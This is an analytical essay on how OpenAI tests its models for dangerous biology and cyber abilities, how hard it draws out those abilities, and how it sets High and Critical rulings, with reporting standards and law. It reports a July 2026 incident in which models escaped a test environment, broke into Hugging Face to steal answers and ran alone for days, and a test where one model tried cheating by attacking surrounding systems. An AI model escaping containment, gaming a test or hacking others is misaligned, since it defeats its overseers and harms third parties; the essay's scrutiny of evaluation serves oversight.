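Whether o3 passed the tacit knowledge test depends on which experts it had to beat. With its refusals removed and browsing enabled, it scored about 77%, according to results OpenAI later published with gpt-oss. That is above the lower expert score of about 63% but below the higher one of about 80%. Those scores are 17 points apart, while browsing raised the launch version of o3 by 7 points, so the choice of threshold could affect the ruling on this test more than any likely improvement in elicitation.

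OpenAI didn't say which cutoff it used. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that the company never explained how it got from the scores to the ruling, or what scores would have changed the ruling. He thought the biology results seemed to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and certainly didn't rule it out. He made similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

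OpenAI could have published the cutoffs while keeping its biology questions secret. A company has good reason to withhold the questions, since they could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data, but knowing that a cutoff was 80% would not help anyone make a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group could still have departed from the published cutoffs, as the framework allows.

More than a year later, in its card for Astra, OpenAI did give thresholds for two of these tests, 80% and 54%, which were the experts' consensus scores. o3 fell short of both, which supports the ruling if OpenAI was already using these thresholds in April 2025. It missed the 80% threshold by so little that better elicitation might have closed the gap. On ProtocolQA, however, o3 scored only 39% after OpenAI fixed problems with the test, 15 points below the threshold, and that is a lot to gain from better elicitation.

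OpenAI gave two reasons for the cybersecurity ruling. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" in the professional challenges, and neither could complete an attack on the cyber range without being given part of the code. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches and analyzes sources, had scored 70% on the professional challenges without using the internet. OpenAI hadn't said what score would be sufficient.

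The second reason is stronger, because a model that can't carry out a whole attack on a simple, undefended network is unlikely to manage one against a well-defended company. An outside test by Pattern Labs, a security company, also gave some support. In that test, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

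Four hard challenges are too few to rule much out, since a model that could solve half of such challenges would still fail all four about 6% of the time. Pattern Labs noticed that o3 sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. A harness that kept track of progress might have prevented some of that. Even so, a few extra points on the challenges probably wouldn't have changed the ruling, because o3 would also have had to improve on the range.

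### Treating a model as High as a precaution

Three months later, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. The model ran ChatGPT agent, a product that could use a web browser and a terminal to carry out users' tasks. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the launch's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, but it applied the safeguards for High anyway.

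*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a review of the card, found that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had, however, changed its standard of proof. It had kept o3 below High without showing that High was out of reach, but it treated uncertainty about ChatGPT agent as a reason to act. It now treated a model as High if its score plus the plausible elicitation gap (*S* + *g* in the earlier formula) might reach the threshold, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

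The same standard would probably have put o3 at High in April. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp", which is hard to reconcile with confidence that they were below the threshold. The delay has at least two possible explanations. The agent had more tools than o3, so similar test scores may have understated how much more it could do. OpenAI was also still preparing its safeguards in April, and it set out its plans for them in June. A company in that position has an incentive to delay a High ruling until it can meet the duties that come with it, although nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did so deliberately.

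NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the change. Its *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's willingness to rule without definitive evidence as a practice other developers could follow. The review of the agent's card noted that the change also meant OpenAI was, for the first time, saying that a system was safe because of its safeguards, not only because it lacked dangerous abilities.

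OpenAI made the same precautionary ruling for GPT-5's main reasoning model in August 2025. Its rulings in cybersecurity took longer to change.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5, main reasoning model (August 2025) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
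| GPT-5.2-Codex | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution |

By the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI no longer let one weak biology score decide whether a model reached the High threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on open-ended ProtocolQA, without browsing, and OpenAI still treated it as High. A similar result had been one of the better reasons for keeping o3 below the threshold.

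### A laboratory trial with novices

High test scores may also overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. OpenAI began treating its own models as High in biology in the same period.

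The trial provides the kind of evidence that Righetti found missing in 2024, when OpenAI argued that a model couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skills but had only written tests to support the claim. The result supports OpenAI's argument. A model can give an excellent answer about a failed experiment, but the person reading it may still contaminate the sample or miss the sign that something has gone wrong. If this is common, the threshold on a written test should be higher than a human expert's score, because the expert also has the hands-on skills.

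But a real benefit can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose, using invented success rates, that the trial had two equal groups and 20% of those without AI finished the tasks. If AI help raised the figure to 40%, a trial with a sample of 153 would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time. It would detect an increase to 30% only about 30% of the time, and an increase of that size would be worrying if it applied to making a weapon.

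Attackers with months to practice might also get more from a model than the novices did, and the trial didn't test models released since. It is still good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase what beginners could do in a laboratory. It makes OpenAI's April decision to rule o3 below High look more reasonable than the written tests alone did, although it doesn't improve OpenAI's explanation of that decision.

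### Three tests that a High model must pass

OpenAI's route to a High ruling in cybersecurity was more systematic. In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*). In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could reach High. OpenAI still ruled its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the threshold (*GPT-5.2-Codex*).

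OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) finally sets out how the company decides. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It matched each skill with a test:

| Skill | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional hacking challenges | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber range | Active defenses, and the clutter of a real network |
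| Working consistently, to spread the damage or avoid notice | CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in real web applications | Flaws in operating systems and other kinds of software |

OpenAI calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them is below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI couldn't be certain that the model had reached High but could no longer rule it out, so the company applied the safeguards.

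This partly answers Stein-Perlman by specifying what combination of results would count. It also follows the logic of a rule-out test. The range has no defenders and little clutter, which makes it easier than a real attack, so failure there is evidence that a model would also fail at a real one.

A rule that requires success on every test is very sensitive to weak elicitation. Suppose a model has all three skills, but the harness or the budget gives it a 10% chance of falling short on each test. If the failures are independent, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a single fault in the harness causes all the failures, the chance stays closer to 10%. One false failure is enough for a negative ruling, whereas a false success leads to a positive ruling only if the model also passes the other tests.

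GPT-5.2-Codex may have been such a case. OpenAI wrote that this model lacked the operational consistency required for High. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest, and gave each model three attempts at each challenge. The difference is about 3 successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the professional challenges.

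If the older model fell short on CVE-Bench, a slightly better harness or another run with the same one could have brought the High ruling forward by one release. The cyber range may have separated the models more clearly, in which case the 3 points mattered little. OpenAI applied the safeguards to the next model, so an error would have delayed them by a few months at most.

A model also may not need all three skills, because human attackers can supply what it lacks. A patient, well-organized criminal group that has few ways to break in would gain a great deal from a model that only discovers exploits. OpenAI's definition of High includes removing such a bottleneck. Its study of past attacks shows that someone had to have each skill, but not that the model must have all of them.

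OpenAI did take one precaution against weak elicitation by counting refusals as successes, as it later did for Astra. This could matter a good deal on the tacit knowledge test, where GPT-5.2's general reasoning model refused or gave only a limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

### What a precautionary ruling settles

Once OpenAI treats a model as High in a category, a low score in that category no longer exempts it from the safeguards. Critics may still think the tests were weak, but better tests would change the ruling only if they showed that the model had reached Critical. This has settled most of the old argument about elicitation for OpenAI's leading models, in biology since July 2025 and in cybersecurity since February 2026.

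The argument continues over AI self-improvement, where OpenAI did not invoke precaution and still relied on a ruling that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High. The gap also still matters for smaller models and for any model whose weights OpenAI releases, as with gpt-oss.

The gap matters more at Critical than it did at High. When OpenAI treats a model as High, it has by default ruled that the model is below Critical, and it now relies on that negative ruling. In cybersecurity, the tests have to show that a model meets neither of the framework's two conditions for Critical. Both conditions involve long tasks with many tools, where a better harness or a larger budget can raise scores the most.

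Precaution is also more expensive at Critical. A company can build the safeguards for High once and reuse them, but a Critical ruling can halt development. A simple rule for weighing this is to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it has crossed, *L* is the expected loss from wrongly treating it as safe, and *c* is the cost of the precaution. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 2, precaution is worthwhile once *p* passes 2%. If *c* rises to 20 and *L* stays the same, *p* has to pass 20%. But the potential loss is greater at Critical too. If *L* rises to 1,000 along with *c*, the answer goes back to 2%. A higher cost therefore doesn't, on its own, justify waiting for stronger evidence, though it gives a company a stronger motive to wait.

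Uncertainty about *p* then becomes important. Two teams with the same score could estimate *p* differently. A team that has tried one basic harness and seen the model fail might put it at 1%, while a team that has seen every improvement raise the score might put it at 15%.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone

OpenAI's first High ruling in cybersecurity led almost immediately to a dispute about which safeguards the ruling required. Some safeguards protect against people who misuse a model, while others protect against a model that might deceive its developers or work against their intentions during heavy use inside the company. Safety experts alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind.

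In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework requires these protections only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

However the policy should be read, OpenAI applied two standards of proof to one model. In cybersecurity, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it had no demonstration of the capability and concluded that the further safeguards weren't required. Applying the precautionary standard there too would have required tests strong enough to show that the model couldn't work alone for long.

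Parts of the system card suggest otherwise. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to long-running tasks that involve research, tool use and complex execution. It said compaction let the model make coherent progress over long periods. It also concluded from the three hacking tests that the model was proficient in autonomous operations.

None of this proves long-range autonomy. Working for hours on a task that someone has set up, with that person available to correct mistakes, is easier than operating for days alone, and OpenAI could fairly distinguish the two. But then it needed to say how long counts as long-range and how it had tested for that ability. As Nolan reports it, OpenAI's answer to the critics was only that the model hadn't demonstrated it.

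The disagreement soon changed. By the next month, OpenAI had a general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. An unplanned event then answered whether OpenAI's models could act alone for days.

### The July 2026 incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to take the test answers. According to Nolan, they reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said this clearly met the standard for long-range autonomy that OpenAI had used in February.

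Critics went further and argued that at least one of the models had reached Critical. Johnson thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

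The dispute over the incident is mostly about whether what the models did meets either of the two conditions in the definition of Critical. The usual argument about elicitation doesn't apply here, because the models succeeded.

The first is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Johnson acknowledged that the incident might not satisfy this. The models may not have exploited the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. One break-in is also weak evidence that a model can break into many such systems.

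The second condition is easier to meet, because it mentions neither severity nor the number of systems. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they worked out that doing so would help. Anyone arguing that they fell short would have to claim that the target wasn't hardened in the framework's sense, that the strategy combined familiar methods, or that a single success was too lucky to show a reliable ability. The framework doesn't define these terms closely enough to decide.

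OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, not Critical. The statement doesn't name the unreleased model from the incident, the one Calvin had asked about.

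The ruling on Sol is hard to reconcile with the incident. OpenAI had placed the GPT-5.6 models below Critical partly because, in its tests, they couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. At about the same time, Sol took part in an autonomous attack on another company. The tests missed something unless the stronger model did the difficult parts of the attack or OpenAI doesn't consider Hugging Face a hardened target.

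They could have missed it because of how the models worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers OpenAI's report on the incident and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The analysis focuses on how OpenAI's agents collaborated in the attack. A test that gives one agent a fixed number of attempts can't measure what several agents achieve by sharing their progress over several days, which in effect gives them a better harness and a larger budget.

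OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That week includes much of what led to the break-in, but a study of it can explain how the attack happened without establishing how OpenAI should have rated the models beforehand.

The original test's score would also be a poor guide, because testers would normally discard stolen answers or count them as failures, even though breaking into a company to get the answers can take more skill than the test was designed to measure.

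### How OpenAI came to rule Astra Critical

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a different unreleased model that was not involved in the incident. It announced this the next day and tightened its controls without waiting for proof, as it had at the High level. Precaution is most burdensome at Critical, so this decision counts against the suspicion that the company would give up precaution once it became burdensome.

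Some news reports described the finding as more definite than it was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, and eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), gave the same impression. On August 18, OpenAI referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The definite ruling came on September 1.

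In the weeks between, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version while producing far less text, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

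Several parts of this process were sound. OpenAI checked that the high score wasn't the result of leaked answers. It also tested Astra with the access it gives approved security professionals, which is less restricted than the ordinary product. It used experts for the part of the definition that automated tests cover least well.

The attack on the operating system gave Astra full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account, which is close to the severe kind of flaw that Johnson had said might be missing from the July incident. A reader could infer that OpenAI reads the definition of Critical as requiring something of this kind, and that the earlier models hadn't shown it. OpenAI hasn't published that explanation, and it would apply only to the first condition.

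Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards much in practice. OpenAI's different rulings on o3 and ChatGPT agent, which had similar scores, fit his view. Astra is evidence against it, because new results led OpenAI to restrict work on the model within a day and to delay parts of its development and release. But the Hugging Face incident had just made caution much more urgent, so it is hard to say how OpenAI would have responded to the same scores in June.

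A capability ruling also doesn't cover whether a model tends to use its abilities without permission. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to build a new test in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This result is reassuring about Astra's behavior, but a better-behaved model can still be the more dangerous one if stolen, so OpenAI was right not to lower the rating because of the result.

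### Safety cases

After Astra, OpenAI could no longer base its safety argument on what its best model couldn't do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it couldn't yet match the rigor of those industries.

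OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safety cases as part of the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI organizes the document around containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and protecting against misuse after launch. The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of incidents. Neither document has a section on capability elicitation or a headline requirement for how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities.

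A safety case built on containment still needs an estimate of *g*. To argue that a model can't escape from its test environment, OpenAI has to know how good the model is at escaping, and a weak test would make the environment look stronger than it is. The documentation could require an explicit estimate, the reasons for it, and the results of the strongest attempt to get the model to break out. The estimate would have to cover several agents working together for days, since that is how the containment failed in July.

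## What outsiders can check

To judge how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, a reader of a system card needs eight pieces of information.

1. Checkpoint. Which saved version did OpenAI test, and did it release the same one?
2. Refusals. Did the model refuse any questions, and how did testers score them?
3. Special training. Did testers train the model for the task, and on what data?
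4. Tools. Which harness did the model have, and could it run code or search the web?
5. Attempts. How many tries did the model get, and did one success count as a pass?
6. Budget. How many tokens or hours did each try allow, and was the score still rising when they ran out?
7. Human baseline. Who else took the test, and under what conditions?
8. Deciding score. What result would have changed the ruling?

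The human baseline and the deciding score help a reader locate the threshold, *T*. The other items help the reader estimate *g*, the largest plausible elicitation gap. If a company leaves an item out, its testers may still have done that part well, but the reader cannot check. OpenAI asks outside evaluators for much of this information in its May 2026 guidance.

### The STREAM comparison

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives because a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by software. The criteria cover most of the items above, plus a sample question, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about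 what the results meant. The standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a weak test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from that spring, grading each test separately.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
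|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form threat questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None met the other seven, which include describing the elicitation in detail. That criterion covers much of what OpenAI's critics complain about, since Reed and colleagues list prompting, harnesses, sampling strategies and computing power among the choices that can change a score. They write that many reports give some basic information about elicitation, but that readers may need more detail to tell whether a better set-up would have raised the scores.

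OpenAI reported human baselines better than Google DeepMind did. OpenAI gave a human score for the virology troubleshooting test, while Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers.

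OpenAI didn't give confidence intervals for the virology test, while Google DeepMind did. OpenAI also didn't publish its preset thresholds, while Anthropic published one for each of its tests. No company met the criterion of stating what would have changed its conclusion, because even Anthropic didn't explain how results on several tests would combine to produce a different one.

The virology test also shows why the format matters. OpenAI had models pick one right answer from a list, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. A reader could easily have concluded that models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify every right answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended one only after the o3 card came out,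 so the misleading result was mostly bad luck.

Righetti is one of OpenAI's critics, and all three graders had helped write the standard. But two of them graded most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and each company could object before publication. The reports predate the standard, so a low mark doesn't mean a company ignored it.

An earlier survey, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information and found OpenAI's about average. Its system cards for o1 and o3-mini each averaged 0.89, against 0.86 overall. Both got a 1, meaning minimal information, on everything except how evaluators were chosen and paid, where they got 0. The 20 reports did especially badly on access and resources, which includes whether safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the testers had. They averaged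 0.35 in that category, so OpenAI's 1 was better than most.

### Three tests from the Astra card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table applies the list to three of its tests:

- In the protein test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI used this test in ruling that Astra was below Critical in biology.
- In the debugging test, the model looks for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI used it to assess whether Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement.
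- In the browser test, the model looks for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and tries to exploit them. OpenAI used it in ruling that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

The marks cover the written description of each test, so some of the missing items may appear in a chart or elsewhere in the card.

| Item | Protein test | Debugging test | Browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Partly stated: "Astra" and a helpful-only model | Partly stated: "Astra" | Partly stated: "Astra" |
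| Refusals | Stated: scores for both versions | Missing | Missing |
| Special training | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Tools | Missing | Missing | Stated: Codex, web access, research tools and up to 64 subagents |
| Attempts | Missing | Missing | Partly stated: describes the successes, not the number of tries |
| Budget | Missing | Missing | Partly stated: 29 hours, then 12 more, at a named reasoning setting |
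| Human baseline | Missing: gives an older model's score instead | Partly stated: the fixes took researchers hours to days | Missing |
| Deciding score | Stated: 0.60, a provisional threshold | Partly stated: Astra fell below a threshold that OpenAI doesn't give | Partly stated: the definition of Critical, without the number of targets required |

OpenAI described its set-up best for the test that Astra passed. Missing details matter more in the other two tests, where OpenAI relied on a low score.

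The debugging test is the most frustrating for outsiders because OpenAI doesn't give the threshold or the number of attempts, so they can't tell how close Astra came to passing. Astra scored 78.05%, which is 32 bugs out of 41. If the threshold was 80%, one more bug would have taken Astra past it, and a second attempt at each bug might well have been enough. If the threshold was 95%, Astra was seven bugs short, and the ruling was much safer.

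Eleven weeks later, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company for admitting this "rather than dodging." With the missing numbers, readers could judge whether the earlier Astra had also come close to High. A mistake about the earlier model would probably have done little harm, because High in this category requires only protection against theft, which OpenAI had already strengthened for Astra.

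Where OpenAI does describe the set-up, readers can find problems themselves. One self-improvement test gives the model 5 hours to improve a small language model, while the original version allowed 10. A low score is therefore weak evidence of what Astra could do in 10 hours. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI was retiring, each problem offered five candidates, exactly one of which worked. Random guessing would score 20% on average, but Astra scored 0%. OpenAI hadn't told the model how many candidates worked, which may partly explain the score, but a result worse than guessing is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

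The Astra card is still more informative than the o3 card in several ways. OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests and, for several of them, also gives the score with refusals counted as correct. For a new reverse-engineering test, it reports results for one attempt and for four, along with the tokens used. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate headings for the tests used to assess each threshold and for "additional informational assessments," so readers know which scores counted toward a ruling.

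### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. The Act doesn't list elicitation techniques, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't must show compliance another way.

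Under the Code, signatories must use elicitation techniques that minimize the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers. Examples include fine-tuning, prompting, harnesses, tools and extra computing power. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and give the model the tools it will have in normal use. The Code doesn't limit fine-tuning to models with downloadable weights, but OpenAI could argue that it needn't fine-tune a hosted model unless it expects realistic attackers to steal the weights.

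California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The act sets no standard for elicitation, so a developer could run a weak test, report it accurately, and still comply.

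OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in 2026, explains how the company meets both sets of requirements. It is OpenAI's official framework under the California act and the public summary of a fuller document required by the EU Code. In its main passage on elicitation, OpenAI acknowledges that better harnesses and techniques create uncertainty, so it treats one-time elicitation results "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling," on what a model may do in real use and misuse.

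OpenAI also says it will "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This is the buffer Stein-Perlman found missing from the Preparedness Framework. As an example, OpenAI cites its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. OpenAI doesn't say how large the margin will be or how it will set it, so the commitment is hard to check.

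OpenAI also says that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold." A better harness or the start of fine-tuning access could be such a condition. The framework requires OpenAI only to write these conditions down, but if it published them with each ruling, outsiders would know when to ask for a new test.

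| Document | Status for OpenAI | What it requires on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | State-of-the-art evaluation, with no list of techniques |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches realistic attackers |
| California act | Binding | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarize results |
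| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's own text, binding through the California act | Treat results as a lower bound and allow a margin |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Voluntary | Highest settings, a model that almost never refuses, and the best available harnesses |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Describe the elicitation in detail |

OpenAI's most specific promises about elicitation are in the Preparedness Framework, which it says covers practices that can go beyond legal requirements. The California act requires a developer to follow the framework it has published under the act, and OpenAI has designated the governance document, not the Preparedness Framework, for that purpose. Testing a model with a poor harness would therefore break OpenAI's own policy but might not break the California act. A regulator could still object under EU law, where the Act and the Code set the standard for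 elicitation.

The two documents also differ on outside testing. Under the Code, independent evaluators should generally test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts."

### What a company can reasonably withhold

Full disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. The prompts and harness that get the most out of a model in a biology test would also help someone trying to make a weapon, and they may be commercially valuable. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, and the details of the attacks, because some machines may still have the flaws. The EU and California let companies keep sensitive details from the public, but the California act requires them to explain what type of information they removed and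 why.

Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and used it to break in. To avoid this problem, OpenAI has built some tests from unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. OpenAI could describe that test in detail without giving away the answers.

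Most of the eight items aren't sensitive. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing that a model had four attempts at a task, for example. OpenAI already publishes several thresholds, even though a deceptive model might conceivably learn one and aim to score below it. For sensitive questions, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 biology study.

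McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give any details that remain secret to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the system card. The statement could confirm, for example, that the testers used the best harness available and that further attempts no longer raised the score. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for such statements when a company had withheld information for security reasons.

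How much readers can trust such a statement depends on how independent its source is. METR's review of gpt-oss, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval before publication. Across the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues graded, information about how evaluators were chosen and paid averaged 0.15 out of 2, the lowest score of any item.

Outside evaluators can run their own tests and publish the methods. SecureBio ran its virology test on GPT-6.2 Astra at least ten times, reported an expert baseline of 21.6%, and compared its assessment with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It had a week between receiving the updated versions of the model and delivering its final report. The assessment could inform OpenAI's release decision, but the public summary came out on December 2, 2026, 15 days after the model's release, too late for a public debate beforehand.

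To check a negative ruling, an outside evaluator needs access to the model and at least the tools, time and computing power that the developer's own testers had. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. A reader with only that result might have put the model below Critical. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents and more than a day to work, and it broke through a hardened browser. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and OpenAI doesn't state their budget. The targets were also different, so the set-up may not explain the difference in results.
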